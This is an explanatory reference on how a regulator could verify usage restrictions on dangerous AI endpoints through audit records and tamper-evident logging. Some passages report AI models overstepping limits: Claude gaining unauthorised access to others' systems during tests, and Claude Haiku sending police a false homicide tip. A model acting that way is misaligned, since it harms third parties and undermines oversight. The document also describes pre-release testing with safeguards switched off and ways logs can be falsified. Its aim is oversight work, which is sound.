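# Audit logs for high-risk AI endpoints: how a regulator could verify a provider's usage restrictions

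## Usage restrictions on AI endpoints and why checking them needs a log

An AI endpoint is an internet address where a company's AI model accepts requests from other software. A drug company's program, for example, might send a question to the address and get back the model's response, usually for a fee. A request and its response, which may be a refusal, make up a call. The company that runs the model is the provider. Anyone with an account and a payment card can use most endpoints, but providers restrict access to a few because the models behind them could help someone do serious harm, such as making a pathogen more dangerous or breaking into a power company's network. These are restricted endpoints, and usage restrictions are the provider's stated limits on who may use them, for what, from where and under what monitoring. An audit log records the calls, and the decisions people and programs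 made about them, in a form that lets an outsider check whether the provider kept to its limits.

The term "high-risk" has two meanings in this field. The EU AI Act applies it to systems that do certain kinds of work, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. The model in such a system may be ordinary, and the danger is a wrong or unfair decision about a person. Other people call an endpoint high-risk because of what its model can do. OpenAI grades its models on its own scale, and in September 2026 it rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems are a useful precedent, but this reference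 is mainly about endpoints with dangerous capabilities.

### How providers restrict an endpoint

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug research, is an example of a restricted endpoint. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general models might refuse, and relies on restricting access as the main safeguard, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The model left preview in September and is now open to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

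Before granting access, OpenAI reviews an applicant's mission, proposed use, governance and ability to control access, and runs business checks on applicants outside government. Using the model through an endpoint rather than in OpenAI's own apps needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Some vetting relies on the applicant's word. In the form for a neighbouring programme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks customers to vouch for their own controls against insiders and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The provider approves an organisation, which then decides which of its staff get access. Resellers add another layer between provider and user. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any intermediary that gives others direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review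 and Approval Before Direct Model Access*.

Limits on purpose are harder to police, because the purpose is often not visible in the call. A vaccine project and someone with no good reason to ask could send the same question about how a virus enters cells. Limits on place have a similar weakness. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that providers already restrict and record the region in which they serve a request. They record where the request entered and where the system routed it, but this does not prove which hardware did the work.

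Providers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and responses and can block them. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI kept the trained refusals for requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons but chose not to use automated blocking in real time. Instead, classifiers and other signals flag suspicious activity, and specialists review it "where available", by a process that depends on the deployment and on the information OpenAI has. A regulator could hardly ever find a breach of a promise in those terms, because a log can help to check a restriction only if its wording is definite.

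The rest of this reference therefore uses an invented endpoint with definite restrictions. A provider offers a biology model to 400 approved organisations, which together make one million calls a day. It has told the regulator that:

1. only approved organisations can use the endpoint;
2. the model refuses a listed class of requests unless the request belongs to an approved project;
3. a person reviews every flagged call within 24 hours.

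### What policies and tests leave open

A regulator could begin by reading the provider's policy, which sets the standard for judging conduct. Providers do act on their policies. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI commits to monitoring and enforcing its rules and warns that customers who break them can lose access. But a regulator couldn't tell from the invented provider's policy whether it reviewed every flag in a given year or none.

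An outside tester can get more direct evidence by sending requests that the model should refuse and counting the refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for OpenAI before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout.

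This work was useful and probably made the product safer. It also shows how much a result depends on the configuration tested. SecureBio got access on 26 October and received new configurations on 6 November, so whether the model refused changed in under two weeks. A provider that switched off a classifier for one large customer in March could still pass an honest test in April.

Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a tester sends the invented endpoint 3,000 requests from the listed class, with no approved project behind them, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The tester can thus be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If customers send 5,000 such requests a day, there could still be almost five failures a day, or about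 1,800 a year. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that the provider treats the tester like any other customer.

Testing hardly helps with the other two restrictions. A tester should try to get in without approval, but cannot see whether a 401st organisation has been using the endpoint since spring. An outside tester also cannot see whether anyone reviewed a flag. Checking either requires records made when the events happened.

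### A strike in Iran and a missing record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that runs Anthropic's AI model Claude, among other tools. In June, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played, if any. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei told Bloomberg.

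Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies. The company's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and Amodei thought the military had followed it. Amodei also argued that military decision makers have to set policy. But Anthropic had itself ruled out two uses of Claude: weapons that act without any human control, and mass surveillance within the US. Because of this refusal, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

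The Pentagon had not publicly claimed responsibility for the strike and was investigating it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised a "thorough probe" in March. President Trump later said the investigation was still open and the strike was not "on purpose", according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon's terms with another supplier, OpenAI, give some idea of its view on who sets the limits. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" and ties human control of weapons to what law, regulation and the department's own policy require. A military has an obvious reason to keep a supplier from reading its targeting queries, and people disagree about how much the companies should see.

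The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's two statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know that it obeyed the principle. That seems right for this strike. Amodei may have had general grounds to expect that a human decided, such as the contract or the way officers normally work with Maven, but evidence that a human did decide would have to come from records of that day.

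OpenAI claims to be better placed. Its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards and security-cleared staff, which the company says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can check on its customer directly, but everyone else still has to trust OpenAI. A regulator facing the invented biology provider has the same problem. The provider may well have full records, but it is hard for the regulator to know how far to believe them.

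### How a log can mislead

Much of the machinery for recording calls already exists. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rest on technology in commercial use, including usage records for each call and the tracing of requests to customer accounts. But that readiness holds only when the company serving the model cooperates. A provider that has broken its restrictions, or a few employees who want to hide a lapse, may not. At the invented endpoint a log could go wrong in five ways:

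- Someone alters a record. A reviewer opened a flagged call after 31 hours, and an employee changes the time to make it 23.
- Nobody writes a record. Engineers set up a second route to the model for a favoured customer and never connect it to the log, or the logging software drops entries on a busy day.
- A record is false from the start. A script closes a batch of flags and enters a reviewer's name beside each. Protection against later changes will then preserve the falsehood perfectly.
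- Readers get different logs. The provider shows the regulator a version with 400 customers and its own auditor a version with 401. Each is consistent in itself, so neither reader notices anything.
- The records are true but do not bear on the restriction. Times, customer names and message lengths for every call cannot settle whether a request belonged to an approved project.

It is easy to miss that a log's records are irrelevant when the log is large, accurate and well protected. The Minab case has the same difficulty. A complete record of Maven's calls to Claude could show what the model proposed and when, but not whether an officer weighed the proposal. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned in Manson and Chang's report that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up.

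### Four technical tools

Defences against these failures draw on four pieces of technology, each of which does less than its name may suggest.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit in a year of records gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as the original. A regulator who holds the hash of yesterday's log can therefore detect any later change to the log without holding the log itself. The regulator has to keep its own copy of the hash, because an employee who can rewrite the log can also compute a new hash to match.

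A digital signature links data to the holder of a secret key. The provider generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a log, its software combines the log's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches both the key and the exact data. If the provider later produces a different log for the same day, the regulator can present the signed one, and the provider cannot easily deny signing it unless someone could have stolen the key. The signature does not show that the log is true, because a provider can also sign a false record.

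An enclave is a part of a processor that runs code and keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside it. If the provider ran its logging program in an enclave, its employees could still switch the computer off, but they could not secretly make the program skip a customer. However, the program can record only the requests that reach it, so it would miss any sent to the model by a route that bypasses the enclave.

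Attestation lets an outsider learn which code an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of a program its own experts have read. It must trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and its experts must have read the program well. Judging by their documentation in May 2026, none of the four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested model responses through their endpoints. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the hardware is already on sale, and estimates that providers could comply with a mandate in two to three years.

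## What each log record must contain

A log can help a regulator check a restriction only if the restriction is stated in a form that records could prove false. For example, the invented biology provider promises that only approved organisations can use the endpoint. The testable version is that the customer held a valid approval at the time of every call, which a single call without one would disprove. Restating the other two promises in this way gives most of the fields a record needs.

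### From restrictions to fields

To check the provider's promise that only approved customers have access, a regulator needs each record to contain the customer's identity, the time of the call and a reference to the approval that covered it. Approvals need start and end dates. Without them, the regulator couldn't tell that an organisation's calls in July came after it lost its approval in June.

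The person behind the call is harder to identify, because the provider approves organisations and lets them choose their staff. The immediate sender is often a program. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how a person may delegate work to a planning agent, which passes a step to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation software usually reduces this chain to one member, typically the latest caller, so a record could name only a program and no human. Tallam proposes keeping the whole chain, but that design is for companies governing their own agents. A provider sees only the part of the chain that its customer passes on, so a record should mark which identities the provider checked itself and which it took from the customer.

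The provider also promises that the model refuses a listed class of requests unless they belong to an approved project. A regulator can test this by checking that, for every request the classifier put in the listed class, either the endpoint refused it or the record names a project that the provider had approved for that customer. For this check, each record must contain the classifier's result, the decision, the rule behind the decision and the project number. It must also contain the exact versions of the model, the classifier and the list, because the provider can change any of them from one day to the next.

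The record should hold the classifier's score as well as its verdict. Suppose customers send 5,000 listed requests a day and the classifier catches 98% of them. The other 100 are logged as ordinary calls, so the provider would appear fully compliant from the metadata alone. To find the misses, a regulator would need a sample of the conversations and someone to classify them again. If about one unflagged call in 10,000 is a miss, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. Many misses probably score just under the threshold, so sampling there would find more of them for the same effort, but only if the log includes the scores. The record should also hold a hash of each prompt and response, so the regulator can confirm that the conversations it receives match the ones the provider logged.

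The third promise requires a named person to review every flag within 24 hours. The regulator would first have to settle whether the reviewer must start or finish in that time, since the wording doesn't specify. A name and a time are weak evidence of a review, because a script can fill in both. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss many serious failures in work that people and AI do together, because those failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

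At the biology endpoint, the reviewing software could record when the reviewer opened the conversation, how long it stayed on screen and what reason the reviewer gave. These records would reveal if someone closed two hundred flags in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each. A regulator could also compare the number of reviews with the provider's staffing. Reviewing 4,900 flags a day at three minutes each takes 245 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, which is more than six reviewers could work.

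### A filled-in record

The record below is for one refused call. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 307-588542 |
| Time received | 3 November 2026, 14:07:32 UTC |
| Customer | Organisation 212, identity checked by provider; approval valid 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| End user | Researcher 38, as reported by the customer, acting through the customer's planning agent |
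| Session | Twelfth call of session 8831 |
| Project | None given |
| Model | Biology model 3.2, with the hash of the model file |
| Safeguards | Classifier 7.1, refusal threshold 0.80; list of restricted requests, version 12 |
| Classifier result | Class 4 on the list, score 0.91, from the draft response |
| Rule applied | Refuse class 4 without an approved project |
| Decision | Refused; flagged for review at 14:07:33 |
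| Tool actions | One search of a public protein database; no other outside connection |
| Content hashes | Prompt c03e…; response 71ba… |

The software should add a random number to each text before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess from its hash.

The review goes in a second record because it happens later, and nobody should have to reopen the first record to add it. Here the second record points to 307-588542. Reviewer 17 opened the conversation at 16:20 on 4 November, kept it open for four minutes and closed the flag, noting that the customer had applied for project approval. The provider refused this request as promised, but it broke its promise about review because more than 26 hours passed between the flag and the review.

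If each record takes up two kilobytes, a million calls a day produce about 730 gigabytes of logs a year. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so storage costs are not a good reason to leave calls out of the log.

### Refusals, exceptions and changes of policy

A log of only successful calls would omit the refusals that the provider promised. It would also hide repeated attempts. If a user reworded a refused question forty times until the model answered, the log would show only one innocent-looking success. Billing records are not a safe substitute because they may omit requests that a classifier blocks before they reach the model.

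Policy changes need their own records. If an engineer raised the refusal threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the call above, which scored 0.91, would be allowed, and its record would look correct because the score was below the threshold. To notice that the safeguard had weakened, the regulator would need a record of the change, with the old and new values, the time, the person responsible and the reason. Edits to the list of restricted requests need the same kind of record, as does each approval that the provider grants or withdraws.

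Exceptions to usage restrictions can be legitimate. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio needed versions with some safeguards off, and a vaccine laboratory may need answers that the general rule would block. The log should record who requested each exception, who approved it, which rule it lifts and when it ends. If the record of every call made under an exception includes that exception's number, the regulator can count the calls exempt from the general rule.

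### The provider's own calls

The provider's engineers also use the biology model, perhaps with its safeguards off. Because none of them works for an approved customer, a log of customer traffic would not record their use.

In 2026 Anthropic had to search its internal records for things its models had done during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests.

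Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. In August, Anthropic identified these and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, checked them for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. It found no other cases as serious.

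The transcripts existed, but Anthropic apparently had no quick way to list the runs that had reached the internet. A field for outside connections would have helped if the software filled it in from actual network traffic. If the software had copied the intended settings instead, the field would have read "no internet access" for all four incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police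 called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the incident until Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The model that sent the false homicide tip had been instructed not to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. But its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A log that recorded only broken rules might therefore have missed the tip, while a log of tool actions would have included it whether or not a rule barred form submissions.

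Anthropic found most of the October cases by reviewing its own transcripts, and it published them voluntarily. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't work out how rare the behaviour is. The biology provider could avoid this problem by listing itself as a customer of its own endpoint, naming the staff who use it, stating their purposes and keeping the same record of each call as it does for other customers.

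### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out three purposes to which the logged events must be relevant: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to these duties, notes that the Act gives no general list of the data to record.

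The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the record described above.

Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months can be too short. Anthropic found the January incident in August. A company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the transcript by then.

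None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The reason for the postponement was delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, according to Recital 40, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Annex III systems on the market before the 2027 date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

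For the biology endpoint, the scope of these articles matters more than their dates. They cover high-risk systems, and an endpoint is not high-risk merely because its model is dangerous. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, explain how the Act divides the duties. If a bank builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the bank is responsible for the tool's compliance, including its logs, and may struggle to get the technical information it needs from that company. The bank's logs would cover its hiring tool but not what other customers did with the same model.

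The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Article 53 requires their providers to prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Neither article requires a record of each call, though a provider may well need such records to report an incident properly. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models asks signatories to monitor them after release but seems to leave the method largely up to the signatories. The biology provider could therefore comply with the Act without keeping the record described above, unless its endpoint also formed part of a high-risk system.

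Technical standards may eventually supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Engineers have also submitted drafts on audit trails for AI agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. A regulator could borrow field names and formats from these drafts, but on their own they do not bind providers.

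### What providers record now

Ansari used the four providers' published documents to rate each of the twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari did not inspect the providers' systems, so the ratings are informed judgements about what the companies say they offer.

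According to these documents, all four providers keep basic usage and account records, but much of the more detailed logging is for the customer's benefit. Google always records administrative changes, but it records who accessed data only if that log is switched on separately. When Google serves other companies' models, it logs requests and responses to a database table that the customer owns. These logs are available only at regional endpoints, so customers who use the global endpoint don't get them.

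Anthropic already signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls, so each company can detect changes when a customer sends the material back. These signatures help the provider recognise its own output but do not yet give a regulator independent proof of where the output came from. All four providers also offer ways to trace which documents a model retrieved, but they do not protect these traces against later alteration. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms records how a provider's own staff handled a flagged call, so the biology provider would have to design its review record largely from scratch.

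Ansari also rates each mechanism against opponents in four roles, with low, medium or high capability. The most relevant role here is the company serving the model. Account identification and request tracing are rated adequate against a hostile company with low capability. If the company has medium capability, Ansari rates only two mechanisms adequate: running the model in an attested enclave, and signing tool calls and reasoning. The enclave rating assumes that providers will start offering enclaves to customers.

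No mechanism is adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Ansari rates three as partly effective and seventeen as inadequate, mainly because such a company can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that keeps the logs. The biology provider probably belongs in the middle group. It could fill in nearly every field in the table with existing technology, but a regulator who suspected it of cheating would have little reason to trust the entries.

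### What no field can show

Even an accurate record cannot establish a customer's true purpose. A project number shows that someone attached the call to an approved project, but the researcher may have wanted the answer for something else. A pattern of calls can be suspicious, such as when a vaccine team starts asking about a virus it has never worked on, but a legitimate change of direction would look the same. Even if the regulator compared the calls with the project's application and interviewed the team, it would still be judging intent from indirect evidence. The provider would do better to promise that each customer has declared an approved purpose and that staff have checked the declaration in a stated way, because the regulator can verify both from the records.

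The log also doesn't record what happens to a response after it leaves the endpoint. A researcher can forward it to a colleague without approval or paste it into another company's model. Tallam warns that individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. Session numbers help the biology provider look for such sequences in its own log, but a customer could split the work among several providers so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. The provider could require customers to record who receives the model's answers, but it would then depend on their staff to log each time they shared one.

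## How a log can show that nothing was changed

In the example above, Reviewer 17 opened the flagged conversation at 16:20 on 4 November, about two hours after the 24-hour deadline. An employee could make the review appear on time by changing that entry to 13:20. In an ordinary database, the edit would take seconds and might leave no trace. The methods below make such an edit detectable. Most are more than fifteen years old, and some already protect web browsing. They cover only records that the provider wrote; the next section deals with calls that nobody logged.

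### Write-once storage

Write-once storage, such as a recordable CD or paper, accepts new data but never overwrites or deletes old data. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, recall that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. They also point out that only write-once hardware can prevent deletion, since cryptography can at best reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission long required brokers to keep electronic records in write-once form, a rule examined in a later section.

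The weakness of write-once storage is that the regulator must trust whoever runs it. The biology provider would buy the device, decide what to write on it and hand it over on request. It could copy the log to a new disk, changing one timestamp, and destroy the original. The regulator would then receive a disk that had never been overwritten. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) raises this objection to commercial "write only" appliances: the security depends on the appliance operating correctly. Write-once storage is still worth having because it protects records from accidents and from most employees, and because the methods below can prove that a record is missing but cannot recover it.

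### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to everything before it. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the records and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the logging software computes

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end and C₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the review is record 500 of 1,000. Changing 16:20 to 13:20 changes C₅₀₀, which changes C₅₀₁, and so on up to C₁₀₀₀. A regulator who kept a copy of the original C₁₀₀₀ can rerun the calculation on the altered records and see that the result no longer matches.

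An employee might look for a different set of records that ends in the same final hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that this is as hard as breaking the hash function. If two different logs of equal length have the same final hash, tracing them backwards from the end leads to a step where the hashes still agree but the data that went into them differ. The employee would then have found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. Kao's proof also covers logs of unequal length.

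The calculation takes little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small Python library that chains the records of AI-assisted work. On one core of an Intel Xeon-class processor at 2.8 GHz, recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain list. Rechecking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. At that speed, the regulator could check a day's million calls at the biology endpoint in about 12 seconds and a year's in about 74 minutes. Nakrani also edited, deleted, reordered or inserted records in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani says, this follows from the way a chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the code has no obvious bugs.

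A hash chain alone cannot reveal a change to its last record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last record, because no later record depended on it. A regulator can close this gap by keeping the latest hash.

More seriously, anyone who can rewrite the log can also recompute the chain in seconds, just as they could a single hash. Nakrani lists this among the attacks that AuditWeave does not stop on its own.

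### Keys that no longer exist

Making each entry depend on a secret that the computer then erases can stop an intruder from recomputing the chain. In the 1990s the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this goal forward integrity, meaning that someone who takes over the logging computer today should be unable to forge yesterday's entries. The journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a practical scheme that Schneier and Kelsey worked out.

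The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₁. For each record, the logging computer uses the current key to make a tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. In slightly simplified form:

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Cⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Zⱼ is the tag for record j, Cⱼ is the chain value after that record, and MAC (message authentication code) is the function that makes the tag.

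Suppose an intruder takes over the computer after record 500, when it holds only A₅₀₁. The intruder can compute every later key but not A₅₀₀, because the hash cannot be reversed. The intruder can delete record 500 but cannot write a replacement with a valid tag. The trusted computer still has A₁, so it can derive all the keys, check all the tags and detect any tampering. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder cannot read old records.

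The scheme cannot protect anything written after the takeover, because the computer will then log whatever the intruder wants. It also cannot reveal tampering until the logging computer next contacts the trusted one. Schneier and Kelsey suggest basing the interval between contacts on how often the owner expects a break-in.

Some later systems store the tags unencrypted beside the records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder can then delete the latest records and restore an older tag, so that the log appears to have stopped there. The paper's own system, Nitro, logs the activity of Linux servers. It encrypts the tags it stores and replaces its key after every record.

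Zhao and colleagues also measured how many records tamper-evident logging systems lose under heavy load. They ran seven stress tests, 30 times each, in virtual machines with 36 logical cores on an AMD EPYC 9654 server. QuickLog2, an earlier system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. Nitro also slowed the computer less, with overhead 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in more ordinary work. In one stress test, which simulated a mail server, most of the time saved came from letting each core sign its own records, and most of the reduction in lost records came from better-timed transfers out of memory.

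The biology endpoint's million calls a day average fewer than 12 a second, so it would be under far less strain. But the tests suggest that a provider should not simply add cryptography to its existing logger. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's tags to a fast existing logger, eAudit, its losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%, and the surviving records would still have passed every check.

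Erasing keys protects a provider against intruders and most of its own staff. It gives little assurance to a regulator who distrusts the provider, because the provider controlled the computer from the start and could have kept a copy of A₁.

### Hash trees

Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest from the first record. Outsiders therefore repeatedly ask it to prove that a particular record is in the log, and that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. A hash chain can prove both, but only by listing every step in between. In a log of 80 million records, proving that one is present would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype arranged the hashes in a tree, which reduced the proof to about 3 kilobytes.

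This is the tree for a log of eight records:

```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The software hashes each record to make the bottom row, then hashes neighbours together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For example:

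h3 = H(0 ‖ record 3)

h34 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The provider signs the root together with the number of records and the time, and the result is the log head.

Suppose the regulator has the log head and record 3, and wants proof that the record is in the log. The provider sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator then:

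1. hashes record 3 to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compares it with the root in the log head.

If anyone had changed a character of record 3, the last comparison would fail. This is an inclusion proof.

A growth proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the regulator kept the log head from when the log had four records, with root h1234, and the log has since grown to eight. The provider sends one hash, h5678, and the regulator combines it with h1234. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are the same as before. One hash is enough here because the old log fills exactly half of the new tree. Growth from three records to eight takes four hashes (h3, h4, h12 and h5678), because the regulator has to rebuild both the old root (from h12 and h3) and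 the new one (from all four hashes).

The proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree. A tree with 20 levels holds up to 1,048,576 records, so an inclusion proof for one of a day's million calls takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If a single tree holds a whole year's 365 million records, an inclusion proof takes at most 29 hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit for growth proofs of one hash more than the number of levels, which for the year's tree is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

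Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Both rates are far above what the biology endpoint needs.

They also extended the tree to prove that a search result is complete. Each record can carry a mark, such as "flagged for review", and every hash above a marked record carries the mark too. If the regulator asks for all flagged calls, the provider returns those records along with the unmarked hashes that cover the rest of the tree. The regulator can confirm that the provider skipped no flagged record without downloading the million others. However, the provider must enter the marks correctly in the first place, and it must choose the searchable fields when it sets up the log.

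These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the provider knows nobody will check a log head, it can tamper freely with the records beneath it. Random checks would soon catch a provider that cheated regularly, so the regulator doesn't need to check every head. But random checks are much more likely to miss a single alteration, so the regulator should also verify an unbroken series of growth proofs.

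### Witnesses and the split-view attack

A provider that holds all the records can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. It can change 16:20 to 13:20 in one record, recompute the 20 or so hashes above it and sign the new root. The new tree is internally consistent, so only someone who kept an earlier log head can expose the change, because the provider cannot produce a growth proof from the old root to the new one. Someone outside the provider's control therefore needs a copy of each log head soon after the provider signs it.

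The provider could send its log heads to the regulator every hour. It could also publish them in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggest, or have a timestamping authority sign each one with the time. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that separate logging computers record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If two AI companies did this, neither could rewrite its history without the other's help. A log head takes up perhaps a couple of hundred bytes and reveals only how many calls there have been.

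Regular heads also help expose false times. Suppose Reviewer 17 opened the conversation at 16:20 but the software recorded the time as 13:20 from the start. If the record is missing from the tree at 16:00 and present at 17:00, the regulator can ask why a review that supposedly began at 13:20 took so long to reach the log. The provider would have to explain the delay, which might have an innocent cause such as a network fault. Hourly heads still leave up to an hour in which someone can alter a record before any outsider holds a hash that covers it.

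Keeping old heads doesn't help if the provider shows different readers different trees, such as the versions with 400 and 401 customers described earlier. Each reader would get valid inclusion and growth proofs for years. This is a split-view attack, and readers can discover it only by comparing log heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it by forking a log at ten different points. Checking a single log exposed none of the forks because both branches were consistent, but comparison with hashes stored outside the log exposed all ten.

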